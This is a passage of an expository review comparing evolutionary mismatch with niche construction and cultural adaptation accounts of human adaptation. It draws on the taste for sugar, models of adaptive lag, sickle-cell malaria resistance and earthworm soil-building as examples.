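# Niche construction and cultural adaptation as alternatives to evolutionary mismatch

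## What evolutionary mismatch means and what the alternatives claim

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when an inherited trait works worse than it once did, or does harm, because the environment differs from the one in which natural selection favoured the trait. Researchers in medicine and psychology use it to explain why people in rich and fairly safe countries still suffer from obesity, allergies, short sight and chronic anxiety. Proponents of two other theories argue that this explanation portrays people as too passive. Niche construction theory starts from the fact that humans, like many animals, build much of their own environment. Cultural adaptation theory starts from the traditions people learn from one another, which can change much faster than genes.

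The taste for sugar is the usual example of mismatch. Sugar supplies energy, and sweet things in nature, chiefly fruit and honey, are rarely poisonous, so *The Human Sweet Tooth* (2006) treats sweetness as a signal of both nourishment and safety. The same paper notes a modern exception in the antifreeze ethylene glycol, which is sweet and toxic and causes a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs. Humans don't need to be taught to like sweetness. Newborns respond to sweet liquids with pleased faces and sucking, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025), a study of twins.

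Eating sweet food on sight was a good policy while it was scarce, but now it is cheap. *The Impact and Burden of Dietary Sugars on the Liver* (2023) reports that fructose consumption rose by 500 per cent over the last century. According to the twin study, only 9 per cent of children and 19 per cent of adults in the UK keep to the recommended intake of free sugars, which are the sugars that cooks and manufacturers add to food and those in honey, syrup and juice. Health authorities link the excess to tooth decay and type 2 diabetes.

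In biology, fitness means the expected contribution of descendants to later generations, not health or happiness. A trait that makes people ill at sixty-five, after they have raised their children, may badly harm their health but barely reduce their fitness. The definition uses expected descendants to exclude luck, so lightning can kill the fitter of two brothers. This also keeps the claim that the fittest survive, a wording that comes from Herbert Spencer according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness, from being empty, as it would be if "fittest" meant only "those who did survive".

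A selection pressure is a feature of the environment that makes some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. Scarcity of calories was presumably one such pressure. People born with a stronger liking for ripe fruit ate better in lean seasons and left more children, who shared the liking. Selection of this kind produces adaptations, which Yong, Lim and colleagues define in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) as inherited traits, typical of the species, that persisted because they helped to solve some problem of survival or reproduction better than the alternatives did. They express the sweet tooth as a rule: if there is sweet food, eat it immediately.

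Adaptive lag is the gap between a population's present traits and those its present environment favours. Every species has some, because selection can respond to a change only after it has happened. Reward mismatch is the kind of adaptive lag in which a pleasure that once guided people to what helped them survive and reproduce no longer does so reliably.

Sugar is a popular example of mismatch, but not a settled one. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* (2014) argues that scarcity in the ancestral environment does not fully explain unhealthy eating, and considers whether gut microbes influence what their hosts eat. *Study protocol of the sweet tooth study* (2023), the plan for a Dutch trial, notes that people also differ a good deal in how sweet they like their food, partly for genetic reasons. Treating the taste for sugar as a single rule that all humans share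 is therefore a simplification, though probably a useful one.

Niche construction, a term from the rival accounts, is the process by which organisms change their own or each other's environment, and so the selection pressures in it. Wearing a coat in winter is a small-scale example. The coat keeps the skin warmer, so in a population that wears coats, cold winters select less strongly for bodies that hold heat well.

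Cultural transmission occurs when people learn behaviour and knowledge from others. A cook may learn to make a spiced stew from her mother, then alter the recipe before her daughter copies it. Sometimes learned practices change which genes selection favours, and genes in turn change which practices spread. Biologists call this gene-culture coevolution. Their standard example is dairying, which made it advantageous to digest milk in adulthood.

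### The three positions

The mismatch view holds that environments can change faster than species evolve. Yong and colleagues write that adaptations typically take thousands of generations to evolve, while farming is about 12,000 years old, industry about 250 and information technology about 50. In *Evolutionary mismatch*, Manus (2018) explains that alleles (variants of a gene) favoured by the old environment persist in a new one that no longer favours them. In *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, Longman and Shaw (2025) suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that industrial change may now be happening faster than humans can adapt. Yong and colleagues think humans may be more prone to mismatch than other animals because humans keep inventing things that alter their surroundings.

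Niche construction theorists draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ingenuity. They often cite the earthworm, whose body still suits life in water. Fogarty (2024), in *Niche Construction*, explains that worms survive on land because their burrowing and mucus keep the soil around them moist, so they have fitted the environment to their physiology. Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, extend the idea to humans. They argue that humans build largely to suit themselves and often invent a remedy when their building causes trouble. Where no remedy appears, selection on genes follows quickly. Laland and Brown therefore reject what they call the adaptive-lag hypothesis, the claim that modern humans suffer an unusually large lag, and they suspect that humans lag less than other primates.

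The theory of cultural adaptation treats copying as the main fact about humans. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one habitat, and that populations manage it by accumulating small improvements over generations. One of its examples is chili. The pepper plant evolved capsaicin, which causes the burn, as a defence against mammals. Infants dislike chili, and attempts to train rats to enjoy it have failed. Yet cooks in the New World put it in meat dishes, where it probably protected people from food-borne disease, and each generation learned from the last to enjoy the burn. A tradition can therefore change what people enjoy, which is relevant to the taste for sugar. *The cultural evolution of technology*, also by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, holds that cultural evolution produces useful tools much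 faster than genetic evolution does.

These positions are compatible, because a population can lag behind its environment in one respect while its own inventions serve it well in another. For example, Yong and colleagues list short sight among the products of mismatch. Laland and Brown agree that reading and other close work brought out genetic tendencies to short sight that had caused no problem in ancestral environments, but they add that spectacles have since removed most of the disadvantage.

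Hygiene is harder to classify because it may well have both reduced disease and created a mismatch. Laland and Brown count drains and water treatment among the remedies that freed crowded towns from disease. Manus counts as a mismatch the loss of parasitic worms, which modern medicine and hygiene largely eradicated from industrial countries. Human immune systems evolved in the presence of these worms, and researchers now suspect that their absence contributes to inflammatory diseases such as multiple sclerosis.

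Proponents of each view concede some points to the others. Laland and Brown accept that the taste for salt, fat and sugar is a real lag. Yong and colleagues accept that people adopt new technologies because they meet needs, at least at first. Boyd and colleagues accept that the habit of copying spreads harmful customs along with useful ones. They still disagree about whether beneficial or harmful outcomes are the norm.

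### Where they part

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Laland and Brown judge how well adapted people are by population growth. They reason that if modern behaviour were largely maladaptive, the human population should shrink, but it grew rapidly after people took up farming, and growth has gone together with technology and medicine. Writers on mismatch more often count illness and distress. The two measures can give very different results for sugar. If sugar mainly harms people who have finished having children, the present environment does little to favour a weaker sweet tooth. There is then a reward mismatch, with much disease, but hardly any adaptive lag. Laland and Brown may therefore not have needed to concede the sugar example by their own measure.

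The disagreement is about more than words, though, because some mismatch writers also argue about fitness. Longman and Shaw define fitness as the ability to survive and reproduce, and they link industrial pollution to impaired reproductive function. Yong and colleagues include below-replacement birth rates in their list of modern problems.

Boyd and colleagues disagree with a group of psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, about whether traditions solve problems that nobody understands. The psychologists hold that a technique works because somebody reasoned out cause and effect, and others then learned the reasoning with little effort. Boyd and colleagues expect many techniques to be causally opaque, meaning that their users cannot tell why each step matters. They argue that such techniques can spread if people simply copy whoever seems to be doing well. The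 use of chili only partly supports their view. The fact that a spice kills bacteria does not show that cooks adopted it for that reason, or that households which used it prospered and were imitated. Niche construction theory is compatible with either view, since a coat warms its wearer whether or not she understands insulation.

Laland and Brown base their estimate of the speed of genetic change on a review by Kingsolver and colleagues of 63 studies of natural selection in 62 species. The median selection gradient, which measures how steeply relative fitness rises or falls with a trait, was 0.16. Laland and Brown say selection of that strength would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans.

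The shift per generation, in standard deviations, equals the gradient multiplied by the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from inherited genetic differences. A shift of one standard deviation in 25 generations at a gradient of 0.16 therefore requires a heritability of 0.25 (25 × 0.16 × 0.25 = 1), which is reasonable for many traits. It also requires selection to push in the same direction for all 25 generations, which is a strong assumption when people keep changing their environment.

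Even under these favourable assumptions, genetic change would be slow compared with the great expansion of the sugar trade, which took about a century, or five generations of the same length. Genetic adaptation also wouldn't spare the people living through it from harm, because it works by some of them dying early or having fewer children than others. Many evolutionary psychologists add that mental mechanisms respond slowly to selection because they depend on many genes working together. Laland and Brown reply that the genetic basis of those mechanisms is unknown in almost all cases.

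The idea of mismatch also assumes an older environment to which people were once well matched, but that environment may never have been free of culture. Longman and Shaw describe hominins, the human lineage since its split from that of the chimpanzees, as living for about five million years among soil, plants and rock on which they had minimal impact. Yet by their dates, the earliest stone tools were made 3.3 million years ago, about three million years before the earliest *Homo sapiens* appeared, about 300,000 years ago. The use of fire may go back 1.5 million years, although that date is disputed. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, argue that even the ape ancestor of humans depended moderately on tools that it learned to use, and that this dependence had become heavy by the late Pleistocene, which ended about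 12,000 years ago.

The two descriptions are compatible. A people can leave the forest much as they found it and still need spears and hearths to survive there, and Boyd and colleagues argue that fire, cooking and weapons put new selection pressures on teeth, guts and muscles. Yong and colleagues say that farming takes up less than 1 per cent of human existence, but this is correct only if the count begins at least 1.2 million years ago, when simple stone tools were already widespread. So mismatch, if it occurs, is a poor fit between bodies that evolved with one set of inventions and the later ones that surround them now.

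The last disagreement is about how quickly culture repairs the damage it does. Laland and Brown have a strong precedent in the towns that first fostered epidemics and then built sewers, but they say only that such repairs come "eventually". Yong and colleagues argue that people keep using new technology to solve the problems each technology creates, and so move further from the conditions in which their adaptations evolved. On sugar, Laland and Brown suggested in 2006 only that diet pills, medication or genetic engineering could "perhaps" fix the problem one day.

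Dietary guidelines now advise people to get less than 10 per cent of their energy from free sugars. *Study protocol of the sweet tooth study*, the plan for a Dutch trial, reports that over the last decade sugar intake held steady in some countries and fell in others, including the Netherlands. Health bodies also recommend eating fewer sweet-tasting foods of any kind, on the theory that people will get used to less sweetness. A new habit would then weaken an inborn liking, the reverse of the chili example. But the protocol reports that evidence for this theory is lacking, and that little is known about how far later experience can change the taste for sweetness.

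## The case for mismatch

Between 1985 and 1991, writers on diet, psychology and medicine each set out the case for mismatch in roughly its present form. In *Paleolithic Nutrition* (1985), the physician S. Boyd Eaton and the anthropologist Melvin Konner used archaeological remains and the diets of recent foragers to estimate what people ate before farming. The estimated diet had much more fibre and protein than Americans were then eating, and much less sodium. Eaton and Konner reasoned that human genes have changed little since people ate that way, so bodies probably still work best on a similar diet. Eating differently, they thought, contributes to heart disease and high blood pressure. Their argument requires only that human bodies had far longer to adjust to wild food than to refined food, not that foragers were in perfect health.

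The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and the biologist George Williams made a broader claim in *The Dawn of Darwinian Medicine* (1991). Amatori (2025), in *The Evolutionary Misfit*, summarises it as the view that many human weaknesses are predictable results of evolutionary compromise and historical constraint. Mismatch is only one such explanation. Another is that a gene that helps people when they are young can harm them when they are old. Strong inflammation helps children to survive infection but contributes to diseased arteries decades later. A disease of old age may therefore become common simply because more people reach old age, and anyone who attributes it to mismatch has to rule this out first.

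In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that emotions evolved as responses to situations that recurred over many generations, and that each emotion depends on cues that were reliable when it evolved. People act on these responses rather than working out what would leave them the most descendants.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may be an example of mismatch. In this game, each of two players earns more money by cheating, whatever the other does. Yet about half of players cooperate, even when they are strangers who play anonymously and only once. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, reports Satoshi Kanazawa's explanation that ancestral people dealt face to face with others they might well meet again, so human minds never evolved to take anonymity into account. This is plausible, but people who had learned from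 their parents to deal fairly would play the same way.

### Why complex adaptations change slowly

Tooby and Cosmides also gave the best-known argument that human minds have not evolved to suit modern life. A complex adaptation, such as the eye, has many parts that depend on many genes and work only in combination. Sexual reproduction shuffles the genes of two parents, so if the parents had different designs, their child would inherit parts that did not fit together. The genes for a complex adaptation must therefore be nearly the same in everyone. A new design can spread only piece by piece, and each piece must be useful alongside the parts that everyone already has. Tooby and Cosmides concluded that too little time has passed since farming began for a new complex adaptation to evolve this way.

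Dependence between parts slows evolution. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, trace one version of this point to the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who argued that a large mutation affecting several traits at once will usually do harm. The argument is often shortened to the claim that traits with many genes evolve slowly, which is wrong. Body size depends on many genes, and breeders can change it within a few generations because every generation contains plenty of variation.

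*Global change, life‐history complexity and the potential for evolutionary rescue* models animals whose larval and adult traits share some of their genes. If the environment steadily changes what is best for the larva but not for the adult, the equations imply that the larval trait falls further behind than it would without the shared genes, by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the genetic correlation between the two traits. A correlation of 0.5 makes the shortfall a third larger, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it about five times as large.

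Tooby and Cosmides therefore have a strong argument against the rapid evolution of new mental mechanisms, but a much weaker one against changes in the strength of an existing mechanism. A weaker sweet tooth would require only a change in strength, so their argument does little to explain why people still crave sugar.

### Why a population trails a moving optimum

The standard explanation of adaptive lag comes from a model that the geneticists Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published in 1993. It concerns a single measurable trait that many genes influence. At any moment, one value of the trait, the optimum, gives the highest fitness, and fitness declines on either side of it. Environmental change shifts the optimum by the same amount every generation.

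As Kopp and Matuszewski explain, the population hardly responds at first, because selection is weak near the optimum. It therefore falls behind. The further behind it falls, the harder selection pulls, until the population is moving as fast as the optimum and the gap stops growing. Lasky (2019), in *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change*, gives Lynch and Lande's formula for this final gap:

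steady lag = k × Vs / Vg

Here k is the distance the optimum moves per generation, and Vg is the genetic variance of the trait. Vs is the squared width of the fitness curve plus the variance of the trait, so a large Vs means weak selection against departures from the optimum. The formula holds because selection in the model closes a fraction Vg/Vs of the gap each generation, and the gap is steady when the distance closed equals the distance the optimum moves.

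Suppose a trait is measured in standard deviations, so its variance is 1, and half of that variance is genetic (Vg = 0.5). Suppose also that the squared width of the fitness curve is 20, so Vs = 21. Selection then closes 1/42 of the gap between the population mean and the optimum each generation. If the optimum moves by 0.01 standard deviations per generation, the mean settles 0.42 standard deviations behind it. If the optimum moves by 0.1, the lag is 4.2, and almost everyone in the population falls short of the optimum.

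The loss of fitness rises with the square of the lag. The smaller lag lowers average fitness by about 0.4 per cent and the larger one by about a third. Kopp and Matuszewski estimate that populations can rarely sustain genetic change faster than about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, so the second case is close to the limit. Populations can change faster for a short time, but with heavy losses. During one drought, the average beak size in a population of Darwin's finches rose by 0.66 standard deviations while 85 per cent of the birds died.

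The value of 20 is somewhat high but reasonable. *Increase in body size is correlated to warmer winters*, a study of a songbird, takes 11 as the typical squared width from earlier surveys, with a long tail of larger values. Using 11 would reduce the two lags to 0.24 and 2.4. Genetic variance can also change, so *Stability and response of polygenic traits to stabilizing selection and mutation* (2014) treats the lag as only approximately steady. Kopp and Matuszewski report that in large populations the variance can rise up to fourfold once the optimum starts moving, which would shorten the lag.

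After a single sudden change, the population approaches the new optimum at the same rate. *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* gives the expected reduction in the gap each generation as roughly Vg/Vs times the gap that remains. With the values above, half the gap closes in about 29 generations, or 580 years at 20 years per generation.

This result supports only part of the case for mismatch. About 74 per cent of a gap that opened with industry 250 years ago would remain today, and about 94 per cent of one that opened with information technology 50 years ago. But if farming had opened a gap 12,000 years ago and nothing had changed since, less than a millionth of it would be left. For a simple trait under steady selection, this casts doubt on Eaton and Konner's premise that genes have changed little since people began to farm.

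The premise can be defended in three ways. The optimum may have kept moving, since farmers also changed their crops, towns and diseases. The trait may be a complex mechanism of the kind Tooby and Cosmides describe. Or selection may be much weaker than in the example. If Vs were twenty times larger, closing half the gap would take about 11,600 years, almost as long as farming has existed. But with selection that weak, a given gap would only slightly reduce how many descendants people left, so any serious harm would have to be to their health or happiness.

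Behaviour can also shorten the lag. Kopp and Matuszewski review models in which individuals adjust to new conditions during their lives, which leaves less of the change to genetic adaptation. If learning accounted for half of each shift, k would halve and so would the lag. Genetic adaptation would also slow, because selection would have less to act on.

### Whether inventions add to the mismatch

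If learning can reduce mismatch, inventions should too, but Yong and colleagues expect the solution to one problem to create others. They give vehicles, supermarkets and the internet as examples. In their 2026 review, they add that the resulting mismatches reinforce one another and become increasingly hard to undo.

Hygiene is the clearest example offered of mismatch. It carries a risk of inflammatory disease, and it leaves people dependent on the cleanliness and medicine that keep microbes away, because their bodies have had less practice fighting infection.

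An invention can also do harm while satisfying an inherited taste. Cofnas describes the suburban lawn as an exaggerated version of the green, open savannah that people seem to have evolved to prefer. Some owners use the herbicide 2,4-D to keep their lawns green and free of weeds. Researchers have linked exposure to it with miscarriage and poorer sperm quality, though these associations may have other causes.

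Yong and colleagues' review is conceptual and does not measure whether inventions create more mismatch than they remove. Under Lynch and Lande's model, the review's claim requires successive changes to push the optimum in the same direction, because a large lag builds up only then. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* examines an optimum that wanders at random. With the same values of Vs and Vg, random steps of about 0.1 standard deviations per generation would typically leave a gap of about 0.46, compared with 4.2 when the optimum moves steadily in one direction.

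The claim is therefore most convincing where inventions all change our lives in the same direction. Cars, lifts and desk jobs all reduce physical effort, so their effects plausibly add up. But some inventions reduce mismatch, as spectacles do by correcting short sight. To show that mismatch is compounding overall, Yong and colleagues would need to count inventions of both kinds and weigh their effects.

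### Two definitions of mismatch

A count of mismatches would depend on what qualifies as one. Cofnas defines a mismatch as a deviation in the environment that prevents or impairs a trait's selected effect, which is the effect that caused selection to favour the trait. His examples include the pale peppered moths of England, whose colouring hid them against lichen-covered trees. When factory smoke killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark, the moths still developed normally, but their colouring no longer hid them. For Manus, mismatch occurs when alleles that used to be adaptive are no longer favoured in a new environment. The moths also fit this definition, because the alleles for pale wings lost their advantage.

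The definitions classify thalidomide differently. The drug stunted the limbs of many babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Cofnas counts this as a mismatch because human arms evolved partly for grasping, and thalidomide in the womb stops them from developing properly. Under Manus's definition it isn't one, since the alleles that build arms are as useful as ever. When other alleles would now do better, selection can in principle remove the mismatch, and Lynch and Lande's model applies. Thalidomide creates no new genetic optimum, and the remedy is to stop prescribing it to pregnant women.

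Cofnas also argues that mismatch need not be harmful. Mice may have evolved ways of escaping cats that are useless where there are no cats, but the mice are better off there. He therefore rejects the definition of Elisabeth Lloyd, David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober, who count only harmful cases as mismatch. One of their examples is a person who lives mostly indoors and burns when suddenly exposed to the sun. Cofnas replies that the burn is harmful, but a life with houses and clothes may still be better on the whole.

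An advantage of this neutral definition is that researchers must demonstrate harm separately. Its weakness is that whether a trait is mismatched can depend on how one describes the selected effect. Body fat in rich countries is not mismatched if it evolved to store energy, which it does extremely well, but it is mismatched if it evolved to keep people alive through famines, because it cannot do that where famines no longer happen. Manus's definition avoids this difficulty, but it requires biologists to know which alleles selection favoured in the past and which it favours now, and they rarely know both.

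### Can mismatch claims be tested?

Critics have long complained that mismatch explanations are just-so stories, because someone can always imagine an ancestral environment in which a modern problem made sense. Amatori partly agrees. He warns against "paleofantasy", the assumption that ancestral life was healthier in every way, and notes that humans never had a single ancestral environment to which they were perfectly adapted.

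The most criticised example is the thrifty genotype. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that genes for efficient energy storage helped people survive famine but now cause diabetes because food is plentiful. Amatori reports objections that famines were less frequent and selected less strongly for these genes than the hypothesis assumes, and that it neglects the many genes involved in metabolism.

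*Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* (Lea, Clark and colleagues, 2023) answers the complaint by setting out what a proper test requires. First, researchers must measure the harm and show that it is more common or more severe in the new environment than in one closer to ancestral conditions. They usually compare industrial populations with people who live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. Lea and colleagues stress that these people are not living fossils, but they eat little processed food and are very active.

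Second, researchers must tie the harm to a particular difference between the environments and rule out other explanations, such as age or medical care. Third, they must show how the environment causes the harm. At the genetic level, they must find a variant that past selection maintained and whose effect on health depends on the environment. In the clearest case, the variant improves health in the old environment and damages it in the new one.

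Researchers have had the most success meeting the first two requirements, particularly for heart disease, where they have compared groups and followed communities as their ways of life changed. The third has been much harder to meet, and Lea and colleagues admit that there are only a handful of clear genetic cases.

The gene *APOL1* is a possible example of mismatch. Some of its variants protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and are common in African populations. The same variants raise the risk of kidney disease in African Americans, who live where sleeping sickness does not occur. The benefit therefore depends on the environment. To show that the harm does too, researchers would need to compare kidney disease among carriers in Africa and the United States. If the variants damage kidneys equally in both places, carriers in the United States have lost the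 benefit but face no new harm.

The other case bears directly on Neel's thrifty genotype hypothesis. A variant of the gene *CREBRF*, found in Samoans, shows signs of past selection, and in laboratory cells it reduces energy use and increases fat storage. Carriers have 1.3 times the risk of obesity, as Neel would have expected. But their risk of type 2 diabetes, the disease he set out to explain, is lower by a factor of 1.6. The failure of this prediction for this variant counts against Neel's hypothesis, but it also shows that researchers can test a mismatch hypothesis and find it wrong.

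Animal studies can be more exact because biologists can sometimes measure the optimum independently of the trait, which researchers studying humans can seldom do. Great tits in a well-studied Dutch population need to time their laying so that the chicks hatch when caterpillars are plentiful. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a study that used this to predict how far laying dates would drift from the best dates as springs grew warmer. Even under mild climate change, the predicted rate of change was close to the highest the population could sustain.

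As Lea and colleagues acknowledge, the genetic test also cannot detect a mismatch involving a gene if everyone carries the same variant, because there is nobody to compare. Tooby and Cosmides argue that the genes for complex mental adaptations are nearly universal, which would make the test least useful for the traits that interest them most.

A physiological mechanism would also meet the third requirement, and researchers could look for one by restoring what the modern environment lacks. Manus mentions proposals to treat immune disorders with parasitic worms. If the worms relieved a disorder in a controlled trial, that would be evidence that their absence had contributed to it. A failed trial would weaken the hypothesis but might not refute it, since the damage might be done in childhood. Psychologists could similarly try restoring the social conditions they think modern life has removed.

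Yong and colleagues count a problem as mismatch only if it involves cues that are missing or that occur at levels outside the ancestral range. This restriction keeps the idea from being used to explain every kind of misery. Anxiety about a real threat and grief after a loss are unpleasant, but they can be normal responses to conditions that ancestral people also faced.

Searches of the UK Biobank and similar large medical databases have found few genetic variants whose effects change with lifestyle, partly because nearly everyone in these databases lives in an industrial society. *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses* calls instead for genetic and health data from genetically similar people whose lives range from subsistence to industrial abundance. It describes one such project with the Orang Asli, the Indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia, whose way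 of life is changing rapidly.

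## The niche construction case: people alter the selection they face

Tests of mismatch compare people in an older environment with people in a newer one. People created most of the differences between these environments, such as processed food, crowding and clean water. Niche construction theorists therefore object to any account in which the environment changes by itself and bodies merely adapt or fail to adapt.

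The Harvard biologist Richard Lewontin raised this objection in 1983. He represented the usual view of evolution with a pair of equations, which Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003) reproduce in *Niche Construction: The Neglected Process in Evolution*:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

O stands for the organisms and E for their environment. The organisms change at a rate that depends on their present state and on the environment, but the environment changes independently of the organisms. Lewontin thought the second equation was wrong. He replaced g(E) with g(O, E), so that organisms and environment each help determine how the other changes. He wrote that organisms construct their environments "out of the bits and pieces of the external world".

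Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) write in *An introduction to niche construction theory* that most readers took this as part of Lewontin's wider criticism of biologists who explain every trait as an adaptation. The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee developed the idea into a separate theory. In 1988 he coined the term niche construction and introduced the concept of ecological inheritance, the altered environment that one generation leaves to the next. He then developed mathematical models with Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman, and in their 2003 book they ranked niche construction second only to natural selection as a participant in evolution. Manning and Godfray (2004) called the book a work of advocacy in their review, *Niche Markets*.

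### How organisms change their own selection

Organisms can change the selection they face by physically altering their surroundings (perturbation), as a beaver does when it dams a stream, or by moving to new surroundings (relocation), as a bird does when it migrates.

Either kind of change can cancel a shift in selection pressure. Laland and Brown imagine early humans in a climate that swings between hot and cold. Without shelter, selection would favour one kind of body and then another, and the population would always lag behind the climate. Clothes, fires and caves shield people from much of the swing, so there is little selection for different bodies. If the land dries out, people can carry water in or leave. This is called counteractive niche construction. A wasp that cools her nest with drops of water does the same on a smaller scale.

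Inceptive niche construction creates a new selection pressure instead, as when people settle in an unfamiliar climate or take up dairying. One activity can have both effects. A nest protects its builder from the weather, but it also favours individuals that maintain and defend it.

Termite mounds are effective counteractive construction. A mound has a thick outer wall full of fine galleries, and in experiments the temperature inside varied much less than the temperature outside. Termite larvae therefore grow up in a narrow range of temperatures.

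Earthworms still have kidneys of the freshwater type, which produce large volumes of urine. They can survive losing so much water because their burrowing and mucus keep the soil around them moist and weaken the forces that hold water in it, which lets them draw that water into their bodies. Odling-Smee and colleagues report that worms in temperate grassland can eat up to 90 tons of soil per hectare each year.

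No worm improves the soil this much in one lifetime. Each generation hatches into soil that earlier generations worked, and this soil is its ecological inheritance. Unlike genes, the soil doesn't have to be copied. It only has to last, and it benefits unrelated neighbours as well as offspring. Spider webs rarely last long, so spiders inherit the genes for building webs but not the webs themselves. Webs have still changed the selection on spiders, because every generation builds them again. When the product lasts, as worked soil does, selection can depend on what organisms did many generations ago.

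### A model with two genes

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman modeled niche construction with two genes in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (1996). The first affects how much of some resource the organisms add to their environment, and the second affects how well they do when the resource is plentiful. For earthworms, the resource could be loose, moist soil and the second gene could affect the skin.

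In the simplest version, the amount of the resource is the average frequency of the building variant over the last several generations. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1999), in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*, extended the model to resources that also grow or decay by themselves. If the organisms only add to the resource, the rule is:

R(t) = k₁R(t − 1) + k₂x(t) + k₃

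R is the amount of the resource and x is the frequency of the building variant, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant k₁ is the share of the resource that survives from one generation to the next, k₂ measures what the builders add, and k₃ is the amount that arrives independently of them, as rain does. The second gene has two variants, A and a. Selection favours A when R is above 0.5 and a when R is below it, and is strongest when R is close to 0 or 1.

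Suppose nine-tenths of the resource survives each generation (k₁ = 0.9), builders supply the rest (k₂ = 0.1, k₃ = 0), and nobody has built before. If the whole population starts building at once, R rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and passes 0.5 only in the seventh generation. Until then, selection still favours a, the variant suited to scarcity. If everyone stops building once the resource is full, R stays above 0.5 for another six generations, and A keeps spreading. For a resource that loses only 1 per cent each generation, each delay lasts nearly 70 generations.

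Real populations start and stop building more gradually, because the building variant has to spread or decline. If selection turns against building, the second gene can therefore keep evolving in its old direction for generations. Niche construction theorists call this "momentum", and they use "inertia" for a long period with no visible response to new selection. "Momentum" is slightly misleading, because A still spreads by selection, with the stored resource favouring it even after selection has reversed for the building gene.

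Learned behaviour can also change selection, even without a gene for that behaviour. The Galápagos woodpecker finch learns to dig insects out of bark with a cactus spine. Finches don't inherit this skill genetically, but the habit has probably favoured beaks that are good at handling tools over the long, pointed beak of a woodpecker.

In *Cultural niche construction and human evolution*, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2001) replaced the first gene with a practice that children learn from their parents. If only one parent follows the practice, the child adopts it with probability b. When b is 0.5, learning alone does not change the practice's frequency. When b is higher, the practice spreads even if it does not help survival, and its frequency, x, rises by (2b − 1)x(1 − x) each generation. It grows from 1 per cent of the population to half in 11 generations when b is 0.75, and in about 230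 when b is 0.51.

The three researchers expect these learning biases to be stronger than most natural selection on human genes, so the resource should build up faster and the genetic response should begin sooner. When the bias was weak, the frequency of A sometimes fell below one in ten million during the delay before the resource made it useful, and a small population would probably have lost it.

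### Three reasons to expect little lag

Laland and Brown use this theory to argue that humans lag only a little behind their environment. Their first reason is that people build things to suit their own bodies and needs. A cup is useful to an animal with a gripping hand that easily reaches its mouth, but of little use to most others. They see no difference in principle between a refrigerator and a store of food, or between air conditioning and a fire. They argue that many of the selection pressures in a city could be much the same as those on the savannah, even though the two may look nothing alike.

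Their second reason is that people solve the problems they cause, as they did by building sewers in towns. Without culture, townspeople exposed to measles, smallpox and typhoid would have had to go on suffering, die out or evolve resistance. Other animals also solve problems they cause, but usually by genetic evolution. A spider on its web is an easy target for birds, and some spiders now deceive birds by making dummy spiders from silk and the remains of prey, a habit that took a great many deaths to evolve.

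The third reason is that populations evolve genetically where repair fails. Laland and Brown expect repair to fail when a remedy doesn't exist or costs too much, or when people don't realise they are causing the problem. Their main example is Kwa-speaking yam farmers in West Africa, who cut clearings in the forest. Water collects in the clearings, and mosquitoes that carry malaria breed in it. Malaria favours the sickle-cell allele, a variant of a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. One copy of the allele gives some protection against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell disease.

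The evidence comes from William Durham's 1991 work. The allele spread more among the yam farmers than among Kwa speakers who farmed differently. The standing water is the resource in the two-gene model. Because it depends on rainfall as well as farming, Laland and colleagues warned in 2001 that yam growing alone would not predict the allele's frequency well. The comparison between related peoples is good but not conclusive evidence, since people who farm differently may also live in drier places or have different ancestors.

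Laland and Brown say that genetic changes of this kind restore adaptiveness, but the sickle-cell allele may restore very little. Suppose malaria kills one in ten people without the allele before they can have children, one copy protects completely, and two copies are always fatal in childhood. The allele settles at a frequency of s/(s + t), where s is the loss of fitness from having no copies and t is the loss from having two. Here that is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. Starting from one in a thousand, the allele would take a little over 40 generations to reach half that frequency, which is nearly 900 years at 20 years per generation.

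Before the allele spread, this population lost 10 per cent of its young to malaria. Afterwards it lost about 9.1 per cent to malaria and sickle-cell disease together. After centuries of strong selection, nine-tenths of the harm remains. A protective gene that is safe in two copies could remove much more of it, so the sickle-cell allele is an unfavourable example of what selection can do. But it is the example Laland and Brown describe in most detail.

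Broader evidence for the third reason comes from the human genome. Laland, Kendal and Brown (2007), in *The Niche Construction Perspective*, cite early surveys that found signs of recent selection in nearly 2,000 human genes. They list the main challenges humans have faced in the last 100,000 years: new climates as they spread from Africa, an ice age, farming, crowding and diseases from animals. Humans brought all of these on themselves except the ice age. However, such surveys usually show that selection acted on a gene, but not why. The geneticists who conducted one survey wrote only that it was "tempting to speculate" that culture had shaped the genome.

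### How quickly genes respond

The third reason also requires genes to respond quickly. Laland and Brown's estimate of one standard deviation in 25 generations amounts to 0.04 standard deviations per generation, well below the usual limit of about 0.1. However, the estimate depends on a selection gradient of 0.16, which is doubtful.

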